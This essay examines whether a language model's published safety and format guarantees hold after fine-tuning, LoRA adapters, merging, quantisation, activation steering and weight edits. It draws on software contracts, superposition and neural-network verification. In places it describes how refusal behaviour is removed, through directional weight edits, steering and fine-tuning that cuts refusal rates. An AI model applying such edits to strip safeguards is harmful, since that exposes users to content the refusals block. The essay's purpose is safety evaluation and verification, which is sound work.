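# Whether a Model's Behavioural Guarantees Survive Fine-Tuning, Steering and Weight Edits

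## What a behavioural guarantee is and how a model's internals are changed

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, billions of numbers set by training. Developers who release a model usually publish claims about how it behaves, such as how often it declines harmful requests, what format its answers take and whose instructions it follows when instructions conflict. A behavioural guarantee is a claim of this sort. It states how a given version of a model behaves, on which inputs and with what strength. Other people then change the model by training it further on their own data, attaching small sets of extra weights, combining it with other models, compressing it or editing it directly. After these changes, some of the developer's claims may no longer be true.

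Such changes are routine for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. The sample it studied more closely included coding assistants and models whose makers had set out to remove refusals.

Suppose a clinic downloads gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. The staff read in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the model got a perfect safety score on requests for non-violent illicit advice, and that it uses a fixed message format with separate channels for reasoning, calls to other programs and the final answer. They fine-tune the model (train it further) on several thousand of the clinic's notes so that it drafts summaries in the house style, and they connect it to software that expects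 the documented format. The notes contained nothing harmful, so the staff assume that the safety score and the format still hold, and nobody reruns OpenAI's tests.

The case is invented, but Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *SafeTune*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on a test of medical knowledge barely changed, but the share of harmful requests it refused on HarmBench, a standard test set, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Medical fine-tuning does not always make models less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports improved safety in the UltraMedical models and worse safety in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. The clinic's assumption could therefore be right, but the staff have no grounds for it.

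### The four parts of a claim

A guarantee has four parts: the behaviour, the set of inputs, the strength of the claim and the exact model version. Write f_θ for a model with weights θ, and D for a distribution of prompts. A typical guarantee is then

Pr[ f_θ(x) shows behaviour B ] ≥ p, for prompts x drawn from D.

*Lumos* (2025) gives the example of a guarantee that a response is safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm. Changing B, D, p or θ produces a different claim, which can be false even if the original was true.

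A description of the guaranteed behaviour has to include the test for it. "Declines harmful requests" and "produces nothing unsafe" are different behaviours, and OpenAI's scores measure the second. Another language model grades each answer against OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of answers it does not mark as unsafe. A harmless answer passes even if it is not a refusal, so the clinic cannot read the score as a refusal rate. The grader can affect the score as much as the model does. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models sometimes respond to safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated graders judge unreliably. Their conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning could change with the choice of grader or test set.

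OpenAI's own figures for gpt-oss-120b show how much the inputs matter. The last two rows concern the system message, which contains the standing instructions that whoever runs the model places ahead of the user's text.

| Behaviour | Inputs | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No unsafe answer about non-violent illicit acts | Older standard set of disallowed requests | 1.000 |
| No unsafe answer about non-violent illicit acts | Newer, harder set, largely multi-turn conversations | 0.692 |
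| Keeps the system message secret | User messages that try to extract it | 0.832 |
| Follows the system message over the user's | User messages that try to trigger a forbidden phrase | 0.780 |

The score fell from 1.000 to 0.692 without any change to the model. The clinic's staff happened to read the first row. Their users' questions don't closely resemble either set, so even before any fine-tuning the staff were relying on a claim about different inputs.

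The model version that a guarantee covers depends on settings and prompts as well as weights. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives a statistical certificate for models that grade other models' answers. The certificate applies only while the model generating the answers, the procedure and settings for choosing each next word, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts stay the same. If any of these changes, the certificate must be recomputed. OpenAI likewise limits its figures to "default performance" unless it notes otherwise. Users cannot always keep the version fixed. In Apple's *For Model Control & Metadata*, an engineer told app developers that they cannot pin an app to one version of the company's on-device model, which changes with operating-system updates, and recommended running evaluations to catch regressions.

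Many published claims leave out at least one of the four parts. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card and about three quarters of the models had fields on safety, but the safety text was frequently little more than a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no test protocol and no description of when safety fails. Such a warning specifies no input set or strength, so no later measurement could show that a modification broke it. Chae and colleagues propose a template in which safety properties apply only to one release and one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and anyone who fine-tunes the model has to supply new evaluations.

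### Enforced, proved and measured claims

Claims vary widely in strength, depending on what backs them. An enforced claim holds because ordinary software outside the model makes it hold. If the clinic's program checks every answer against the expected format and discards any that fails, no malformed answer reaches a patient's record, whatever the model's weights are. But the check does not ensure that the model produces enough usable answers. After fine-tuning, the program might discard one answer in a thousand or one in three.

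Downloaded weights do not come with this kind of enforcement. OpenAI warns that some developers will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections around the models it hosts. A host can also enforce a test. Microsoft, for example, evaluates each model fine-tuned on its Azure service for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. The result is still a measurement of the model's behaviour, even though the test is mandatory.

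A proved claim is a mathematical result about what the function f_θ can output. *BEAVER* (2025) computes bounds guaranteed to contain the true probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a property. The paper also notes that most of the field considers such verification infeasible for models of this size. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) defines its object as a language model "with fixed parameters θ". This condition matters for the clinic because fine-tuning replaces θ, so a theorem about the downloaded model is still true but no longer applies to the model in use.

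A measured claim rests on a sample of prompts. The tester counts how often the behaviour appears and computes an interval for the true rate. If a model declines all 100 harmful requests in a sample, the usual exact method (Clopper–Pearson) gives a 95% confidence interval from about 96.4% to 100%. This interval accounts for chance in which prompts were drawn, but it does not cover prompts drawn from a different source or a model whose weights have changed.

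Most published "guarantees" are measured tendencies. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) is plainer about this than most papers, stating that its results describe behaviour under the tested protocols and do not guarantee safety in deployment. Much of the interface, meaning what users and other programs rely on at the model's boundary, is also a tendency. For example, the official order of authority in gpt-oss (system, developer, user, assistant, tool) is trained into the model rather than enforced by software. OpenAI collected examples of conflicting messages and trained the model to favour the higher-ranking one, which succeeded only partly, as the table above shows. Similarly, the model produces the message format because training made it very likely, and nothing in the weights file prevents other output.

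### Weights, layers and activations

To see how a change reaches behaviour one needs a rough picture of the computation. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights, most of them arranged in 36 layers. The program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, 2,880 of them in this model. Each layer then computes an update from the current list h and adds it:

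h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)).

The update F_ℓ consists mainly of multiplications by weight matrices, and its attention module also uses the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, another matrix converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. The model computes new intermediate numbers, called activations, for each input, but uses the same weights for all inputs.

What a model computes after layer ℓ depends on the prompt only through the activations at that layer. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) writes this as f_θ(x) = f_θ^(>ℓ)(h_ℓ(x)), where h_ℓ(x) is the activations at layer ℓ and f_θ^(>ℓ) is the rest of the network. Someone can therefore change the model's behaviour by changing its stored weights, or by leaving the weights alone and changing the activations as the model runs.

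### The kinds of change

Fine-tuning changes weights by repeated small steps,

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

The loss L is high when the model assigns low probability to the training examples. Its gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how much L changes when that weight changes slightly, and η sets the step size. The clinic's staff compute L only from their notes, so it contains no term for refusals or message format. The dataset can be small. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and mentions improvements with 50 to 100. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. In the cycle that OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes, the system samples several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and a gradient step makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

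An adapter confines the training to a small set of added weights. The usual kind comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices B and A:

W' = W + BA.

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. Training usually starts with B at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so the adapter contributes nothing at first. After training, the user can keep the adapter as a separate file or permanently add BA to W.

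*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix dimension and uses a rank of 8. For a square matrix of that size, the adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the 16,777,216 in the matrix itself. The adapter can still change every entry of W, because the product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the small number of weights doesn't show that most of the model or its behaviour is untouched. The number of weights doesn't limit the size of the change either. *Randomized Asymmetric Chain of LoRA* (2024) writes the update with a multiplier in front of BA, and doubling the multiplier doubles the change to W without adding any weights.

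A weight edit has the form W' = W + ΔW, where someone calculates ΔW directly instead of training it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edit out refusals this way. They find a direction d in activation space, scaled to length one, that goes with refusing, and in each matrix that writes to the activations they set

W' = W − ddᵀW.

The subtracted term is the part of the matrix's output that points along d. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the term can be specified with 8,192 numbers, an eighth as many as the adapter above. Yet edits of this type, some at partial strength, cut the average refusal rate of five models from 90% to 6%, which is a good reason not to judge a modification by its parameter count.

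Merging combines models that share an architecture as a weighted sum, W' = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ + …, with no further training. The coefficients may be negative. One repair in the library of Seth and colleagues adds to a fine-tuned model the difference between a safety-trained model and its base:

θ' = θ + a(θ_aligned − θ_base).

The coefficient a has to be chosen carefully. On the clinical model, setting a to 0.2 raised the HarmBench refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0%, but in a separate run the refusal rate was 13.5% after a full-strength patch.

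Quantisation rounds each weight to a coarser grid so that the model takes less memory. The simplest form is w' = s × round(w/s), where s is the grid spacing, so no weight moves by more than s/2. OpenAI stores over 90% of the weights of gpt-oss at 4.25 bits each, which lets the larger model fit on a single 80-gigabyte processor. OpenAI also ran the later stages of training with this rounding in place, so the published scores are for a rounded model. But if a developer tests a model at 16 bits and someone later rounds it to 4, the resulting weights differ from the ones tested.

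Activation steering leaves the stored weights alone and shifts the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + αv.

The steering vector v is often a difference of averages: the mean activation over prompts that bring out a behaviour, minus the mean over prompts that do not. The factor α sets the strength. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* expresses the size of the shift as a fraction of the typical length of the activations and tries values up to 0.24. Because steering leaves the weights file unchanged, checking the file does not reveal whether steering is on, so a full description of the model version has to include the vector, the layer and the strength. Some changes to activations can also be made by editing the weights, however. Glass and colleagues show that removing a direction from the activations is equivalent to the edit W − ddᵀW, while a constant shift such as αv cannot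 be folded into the weight matrices.

### Survival of the behaviour and survival of the change

Suppose the clinic tests its model, finds that refusals have dropped, and patches the weights to bring them back. A few months later, the staff fine-tune again on new notes. They may want to know whether the behaviour OpenAI originally gave the model has survived the clinic's changes, and whether the clinic's own patch will survive the new training. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists these as separate issues, namely whether safety properties persist through updates and how learned changes carry over into successor models.

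Whether an edit stays in a model's weights and whether its effect on behaviour lasts are separate questions. After Glass and colleagues edited refusal out of five models, ordinary supervised fine-tuning brought the average refusal rate back up from 6% to 61%, although the edit stayed almost entirely in place in the weights. Anyone who inspected only the weights would have expected the models to keep complying with harmful requests. Whether it is welcome that a change fails to last depends on what the change was for.

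## How learned internals differ from software components

The clinic's staff assumed that training a model to write summaries would not change its refusals or message format. Such an assumption is often sound in ordinary software. Programmers can rewrite a component's internals without rechecking every program that uses it, because they designed the component so that other code cannot depend on those internals.

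### Hiding decisions behind an interface

The classic account of this practice is Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which compares two designs for a small program. The program reads lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. In the first design, each module handles one processing step, and the modules share tables in memory. In the second, each module hides one design decision, and other modules reach its data only by calling functions. For example, CHAR(r,w,c) returns a character given its line, word and position, however the text is stored. Parnas then goes through five decisions that a programmer might later want to reverse.

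| Decision to be changed | Modules affected, first design | Modules affected, second design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input format | One | One |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing characters four to a machine word | All | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of the shifts themselves | Circular shifter, alphabetizer, output | Circular shifter |
| Alphabetizing everything once, in advance | Alphabetizer, output | Alphabetizer |

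The last change stays inside one module in the second design because the alphabetizer's users cannot detect when the sorting happens.

Parnas also pointed out that the two designs could produce identical running code. The modules exist in the source text and specifications, and the compiled program may have no more visible boundaries than a weights file does. The difference is that a programmer edits the source, where the parts are separate, and then recompiles, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model has no such source and changes the running form directly. The nearest equivalent in software is patching the bytes of a compiled program whose source code is lost.

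### The contract of a sorting routine

An interface needs a statement of what the component does. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, describes this statement as a contract between a routine and the code that calls it. The precondition is what the caller must ensure beforehand, and the postcondition is what the routine must deliver in return. For a routine that sorts a list, the contract could be:

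- Precondition: any two items in the list can be compared.
- Postcondition: the result is in ascending order and contains exactly the items of the original list, each as many times as before.

Without the second half of the postcondition, a routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy the contract. An out-of-order result is a bug in the routine unless the caller supplied items that cannot be compared, in which case the bug is in the caller and the contract requires nothing of the routine. Meyer adds a "No Hidden Clauses" rule, under which a caller who meets the stated conditions is entitled to the result, and nobody can add further conditions.

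The contract does not specify the method. In *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers*, Ellis and Drossel (2019) use the example of bubblesort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, and note that mergesort, quicksort or heapsort could fill the same role. These algorithms make different comparisons and hold different intermediate values, but replacing one with another does not invalidate any argument about the larger program that relies only on the contract.

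*A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) states the general condition for replacing objects of one type with objects of another. If a property φ(x) is provable for all objects x of type T, then φ(y) should hold for all objects y of any subtype S. The paper shows why matching input and output types is not enough. A stack returns the item added last and a queue returns the item added first, but both can have "put" and "get" operations that handle the same kinds of values. A compiler's type check could accept either one, but a program written for a stack would probably fail when given a queue.

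A fine-tuned model resembles the queue in this example. It loads in the same software as the original, takes the same prompts and returns text, but this compatibility has no bearing on whether it still refuses harmful requests. Liskov and Wing's condition also concerns properties that someone can prove from a specification. Most claims in a model card are measurements, so the condition applies to few of them.

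A programmer also needs to know what a routine leaves alone. Liskov and Wing discuss a common obstacle called aliasing, where two names refer to one object, so that a change made through one name shows up when the program reads the object through the other. Separation logic, a system for proving programs correct that John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, deals with aliasing through its frame rule:

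if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}.

Here {P} C {Q} means that if statement P is true before the code C runs, then Q is true when it finishes. The star means that the statements on either side of it describe separate areas of memory. C must also not assign to any variable that R mentions. If C is the sorting routine and P and Q describe the list, R can be any fact about the rest of memory, such as a patient's address. A programmer who has proved the routine correct for the list can use this rule to conclude that the address is unchanged without looking at it again, which is called local reasoning.

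Engineers can reason about a software component on its own only if it is separate from the others. In a language model, prompts that call for a summary and prompts that call for a refusal pass through many of the same weights, so a training step meant to improve summaries also changes weights the model uses when it refuses. This resembles aliasing in software, where two names refer to the same memory and a change made through one affects the value read through the other.

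### Entanglement in learned systems

A more basic reason that a learned component usually lacks a contract is that developers cannot specify the desired behaviour precisely. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) observe in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that developers need machine learning exactly when they cannot express the desired behaviour in program logic without relying on outside data. A few lines of code can check whether a list is in ascending order, but nobody has a comparable formula for "declines harmful requests", so developers train the model on examples.

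The same paper sums up the entanglement of learned systems as "changing anything changes everything", a principle about training. If a developer adds or removes an input feature, or changes the distribution of one, and then retrains the model, the weights on all the other features may change. Sculley and colleagues also apply the principle to learning settings, data selection and nearly every other adjustment.

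Suppose a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the true relation is y = 2x₁, and x₂ happens to equal x₁ in all the data. Gradient descent starting from zero sets both weights to 1. If the developer then removes x₂, every prediction is half what it should be. Retraining without x₂ raises w₁ to 2, although nothing about x₁ has changed.

After the retraining, however, the predictions on this data are the same as before, even though all the remaining internals changed. The slogan can therefore be literally true of the weights without the behaviour changing. The paper draws on experience with prediction systems at Google and does not count how often one adjustment disturbed something else. Its wording for the weights, that they "may all change", is also weaker than the slogan.

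In *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, Amershi, Begel, Bird and colleagues (2019) concluded from interviews and a survey at Microsoft that AI components are harder to handle as distinct modules than ordinary software components. One reason is that models do not combine the way libraries do. At the time, a developer could not take a model of English, add a separate model for ordering pizza and expect the two to work together. The other reason is that models affect one another's training and effectiveness even when their code is separate. Improving one model can therefore make the whole system worse, because the other parts had adapted to the old version. Sculley and colleagues describe a case of this in ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. An ensemble often works well because its members make different mistakes, so improving one member can hurt the ensemble if its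 remaining mistakes coincide more with the others'.

The Microsoft evidence is self-reported and comes from volunteers at one company. Some of the engineers also said that they arrange larger multi-model systems in conventional layers to make errors easier to trace, so boundaries between models still had some use despite entanglement. Both papers are mostly about how separate models, data sources and settings affect one another. The clinic has a single network, and understanding how its behaviours could be entangled requires looking at how a network stores information.

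### More features than dimensions

Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, often describe activations in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a sentence mentions a medicine. On this view each feature has a direction in the space of activations. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activations are the sum

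h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where W₁, W₂, … are the directions. Later parts of the network can read a feature by taking the dot product of h with its direction. If all the directions are perpendicular, each reading depends on one feature only. But a space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested what small networks do when they have more features than that. They trained networks to squeeze a list of artificial features into a shorter list and then recover the original:

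h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned offset for each feature. One set of experiments used 20 features and 5 dimensions, and another used 80 and 20. When the features were always active, the network stored only the most important ones, as many as it had dimensions. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Overlap causes interference: when one feature is active, others appear slightly active. Rare features seldom interfere because they are seldom active together, and a negative offset followed by ReLU can remove small errors. Networks without the ReLU did not develop superposition.

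A two-feature case shows what this could mean for someone modifying a model. Let u and v be directions of length one that lie 80 degrees apart, so that u · v = cos 80° ≈ 0.17. Suppose that v stands for "this request is harmful", its reading is currently 0, and the network refuses when the reading exceeds 0.15. Someone now steers the model by adding 1.0 × u to the activations, perhaps to make it more formal. The new reading for harm is

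v · (h + u) = v · h + v · u ≈ 0 + 0.17 = 0.17.

This reading is above the threshold, so the model refuses a harmless request, even though the person steering it did not intend to affect refusals. If u and v were 90 degrees apart, their dot product would be zero and steering would not change the reading.

Weight changes can have the same effect. If further training rotates u to 70 degrees from v, their overlap roughly doubles, to 0.34. The harm reading then rises more than before whenever the first feature is active, even though v and the threshold have not changed.

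With two features, an editor can avoid the leak by adding u − 0.17v instead of u, which leaves the harm reading at 0 and still raises the first reading by about 0.97. This correction generally stops working when there are more features than dimensions. To change only one reading, the editor needs a change perpendicular to all the other directions, and once those directions span the whole space, only a change of zero is perpendicular to all of them. For example, with three features in a plane, no two of them on the same line, moving one reading always moves at least one of the others.

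The threshold offers some protection because a shift below it has no effect. A threshold of 0.20, for example, would block the leak of 0.17. But training fits such thresholds to the interference on the training data, and a later modification can produce more interference. Steering with 1.5 × u would shift the harm reading by 0.26, which exceeds even a threshold of 0.20.

This example does not show how often behaviour changes in a real model, because that depends on angles and thresholds that nobody has measured across a whole model. The 80-degree angle is invented, and it probably overstates the overlap between two unrelated features. In gpt-oss-120b, whose activations are lists of 2,880 numbers, two randomly chosen directions would typically have a cosine of about 1/√2880, or 0.019. One feature at strength 1.0 would then leak far too little to cross a threshold of 0.15. About 65 such features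 would have to be active together for their combined leak to typically be that large. However, a trained network's directions are not random, and related features could overlap much more.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) return to the problem in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, which also uses toy models. They now consider interference a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to reasoning about a model more broadly. A behavioural guarantee needs this broader reasoning because it covers a whole distribution of inputs.

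Entanglement means that a change aimed at one behaviour can alter another, and a model has no interface contract to prevent this. The clinic's staff therefore cannot infer from the content of their notes that refusals are intact. But entanglement is compatible with both the fall in refusals that Seth and colleagues measured after medical fine-tuning and the improved safety of the UltraMedical models. Only experiments can show which outcome is more common.

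### Leaky contracts and modular networks

One objection is that software components are harder to replace safely than this comparison suggests. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the contract says. Suppose a clinic takes a list of appointments in order of time and sorts it by doctor. Bubblesort never swaps equal items, so each doctor's appointments stay in order of time. Quicksort, in its usual form, can scramble them. Replacing bubblesort with quicksort can therefore ruin the schedule without breaking the sorting routine's contract. Sculley and colleagues describe a related problem with learned models, in which "undeclared consumers", other systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge, may break when the model changes.

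The objection is right that passing a contract's tests does not protect every user, but in the software case the clinic can sort by doctor and then by time. The contract can express that requirement, and any correct routine will then work. Parnas's approach also reduces the problem, because users cannot depend on what an interface does not reveal. He criticised his own second design for fixing the order of the circular shifts, which callers did not need and which ruled out some simpler implementations. But a chat model's interface is open-ended text, so users can see and come to rely on its tone, length and habits of refusal, most of which nobody has specified.

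Neural networks can also be modular, at least in their connections. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) calls a network modular if it divides into subnetworks with many connections inside them and few between them. One standard measure, Q, is the fraction of connections that fall inside groups minus the fraction expected if the connections were random. If 80% fall inside groups and chance would give 50%, Q is 0.3. A high Q means that the connections are clustered, but not that each cluster has its own job or that changing one leaves the others' behaviour intact. The review also notes that dividing a task into meaningful subproblems is usually difficult, because people tend to use neural networks on problems they understand poorly.

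Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernandez-Tejera (2019), in *Modularity as a Means for Complexity Management in Neural Networks Learning*, built a modular neural network that sorts lists of digits from 0 to 9 using two pointers. A control network chooses among five operations, such as moving a pointer or swapping two digits, and separate modules carry them out. The modules have a common interface, and developers can train them separately and then assemble them, or train the whole system at once. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues report that the modular version was competitive with a single undivided network and trained faster. They expect that developers could later replace a module with a better algorithm without side effects. But the designers chose the module boundaries themselves and used a sorting algorithm they already knew to generate step-by-step training examples, and no such algorithm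 exists for refusing harmful requests.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), looked for modules in small networks that nobody had designed to be modular. They trained the networks on tasks such as arithmetic, froze the weights, and searched for the smallest set of weights that each function needed. The networks often used different weights for different functions, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to change one function alone. But they also tended to learn the same function twice. A programmer would have written one addition routine and called it twice, but a network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers used largely separate weights for each pair, so correcting the addition for one pair would not have fixed it for the other.

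In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules* (2020), Pan and Rajan split image classifiers into one module per output class. They could then reuse a module in another classifier or replace it without retraining. Their four datasets consisted of small images of handwritten characters and clothing, with classes that were fixed and known in advance. A language model has no output class for "harmful request", so there is no obvious place to split it in a similar way.

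Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, imposes some separation during training by letting a developer decide which weights each training example may update. The team directed unwanted material into a chosen region of language models with under a billion weights, then deleted that region. The developer has to decide what to separate before or during training, so the method comes too late for someone who downloads a finished model. Such a user can keep an adapter in a separate file and detach it later, or search the weights for those that matter most to refusals, but neither step gives the original model internal boundaries.

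In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They could isolate small groups of connections that performed simple tasks, such as closing a string in program code with the right quotation mark. Making the weights sparser made the models easier to understand but less capable. The researchers had not found a way to keep models this interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and gpt-oss-120b has over a thousand times as many.

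## Proofs about a network and checks enforced outside it

A developer who cannot separate a network's behaviours can still try to prove a statement about its output by treating the whole network as one large formula. Such a proof covers every input in a stated range, including untested ones. But it depends on the network's weights, so changing them can invalidate it.

### Interval bounds worked by hand

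Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂,

and its developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 3. Interval verification works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so h₂ lies in [0, 1]. Adding the upper ends gives y ≤ 3, which completes the proof.

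Suppose fine-tuning raises the weight on h₂ from 1 to 1.5. The same calculation gives y ≤ 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so the proof fails. The property is still true, because y is at most 2.5, at x = (1, 0). The interval bound is too high because it combines h₁ = 2, which requires both inputs to be 1, with h₂ = 1, which requires x₂ to be 0. If the weight rises to 2.5 instead, y reaches 3.5 at x = (1, 0) and the property is false.

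| Weight on h₂ | Interval bound on y | True maximum of y | Is y ≤ 3 true? | Do intervals prove it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | No | No |

Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) explain in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* that verifiers of this kind are sound but incomplete, which means that anything they prove is true, but they can fail to prove something true. A network may therefore still have a property that the verifier can no longer prove.

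A verifier can often recover a lost proof by splitting the inputs into smaller ranges. With the weight at 1.5, the verifier can split the range of x₂ into [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. In the first half, h₁ is at most 1.5 and h₂ at most 1, so y ≤ 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. In the second half, h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at most 0.5, so y ≤ 2 + 0.75 = 2.75. Both bounds are within the limit, so the verifier has proved the property again.

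This method takes extra computation, and the amount grows as the true maximum approaches the limit. At a weight of 1.9, it needs ten equal slices of x₂, and at 1.99 it needs a hundred. A modification can thus leave a property true while greatly increasing the computation needed to prove it.

### Reusing proof work after the weights change

Most verifiers start from scratch whenever the weights change, however slightly. Since about 2020, researchers have developed several ways to reuse earlier work.

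One option is to prove the property in advance for a range of weights. In the worked example, if the weight on h₂ can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, the two half-ranges of x₂ still give upper bounds of 3 and 2.75, so a single proof covers every network in that range. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) does this for whole networks by replacing each weight with an interval. Wei and Liu tested the method on a four-layer network that predicts human motion, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, while gradient steps kept changing its weights. Using weight intervals and reusing the earlier input splits cut the average verification time from 11.55 to 0.43 seconds. When only the last layer changed, a further shortcut reduced the time from 11.40 to 0.12 seconds.

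This experiment is the closest of its kind to fine-tuning, but it covers only a short stretch of training. Wei and Liu made their intervals five times as wide as the largest change in a single step, so five such steps in the same direction could use up the margin. The verifier must then build new intervals around the current weights. If the clinic trained on 5,000 notes, 16 at a time, training would take more than 300 steps. Wider intervals would cover more steps, but they loosen the bounds and leave fewer properties provable. Even before widening the weights into intervals, the verifier had proved the motion property for only about 94% of sampled inputs.

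A second approach is to bound the difference between the old and new networks' outputs. In the worked example, raising the weight on h₂ from 1 to 1.5 adds exactly 0.5 × h₂, which is at most 0.5, to the output. Splitting the range of x₂ in half shows that the original y is at most 2.5, so the new y is at most 3. Subtracting the two output intervals, [0, 3.5] and [0, 3], would give a difference anywhere from −3 to 3.5, because this method doesn't require both networks to receive the same input.

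Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, built a tool that tracks such differences neuron by neuron. It tries to prove that

|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε

for every input x in a chosen region, where f is the original network and f′ the changed one. They first gave two existing verifiers a pair of identical networks, and neither could prove that the outputs were the same. ReluDiff did so in under a second. The main test shortened weights from 32 to 16 bits in networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and activity recognition from smartphone sensors. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while neither of the other tools proved more than 413.

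A small difference in outputs guarantees that a behaviour survives only if the original network had a large enough margin. For the digit classifiers, Paulsen and colleagues set ε to 1. If every score moves by less than 1, the winning digit's lead shrinks by less than 2, so a digit that originally led by at least 2 still wins, but one that led by 0.5 might not.

FANC, a 2022 method by Ugare and colleagues, reuses part of a proof at an intermediate layer. The verifier finds a region of activations, called a template, from which the rest of the network always gives an acceptable output. If it can show that the activations for a new range of inputs fall inside the template, it can skip the remaining layers. In the worked example, the box with h₁ up to 2 and h₂ up to 1 is a valid template for the original network. When the weight is 1.5, the box is too large because its corner gives 3.5, but shrinking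 the range of h₂ to [0, 2/3] makes it valid again. FANC makes a similar adjustment for each modified network, which takes less computation than creating new templates.

The templates reduce the work, but the verifier still has to compute the modified network's activations up to the template layer and check that the adjusted template is valid.

The fourth approach reuses the record of how a verifier split the problem into cases. A verifier can split on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative, instead of dividing the inputs into ranges. In the worked example, when x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2. When x₁ − x₂ is positive and the weight is 1.5, y = 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is at most 2.5. With the weight at 2.5, the second formula becomes 3.5x₁ − 1.5x₂, which reaches 3.5 and violates the property. The same split is enough to check the property for all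 three weights, so a verifier that stores it doesn't have to search for it again.

This search takes longer on larger networks. Splitting on all 300 neurons of a network would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so verifiers try to find the few splits that matter. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the splits that worked on the original network and discards those that contributed little. In the best case, IVAN took 1.73 seconds, compared with 75.54 for the ordinary verifier. Its speedups were usually smaller for 8-bit quantisation than for 16-bit, which changes the weights less.

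Ugare and colleagues then changed every weight at random by up to 2%, 5% or 10%. At 2%, reuse made verification 1.3 to 2 times as fast on all five image networks. At 10%, reuse was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five, because the old splits no longer suited the new network. They consider even the 2% change larger overall than quantisation, pruning (deleting weights) or fine-tuning normally causes, but they did not experiment on fine-tuned networks to check this.

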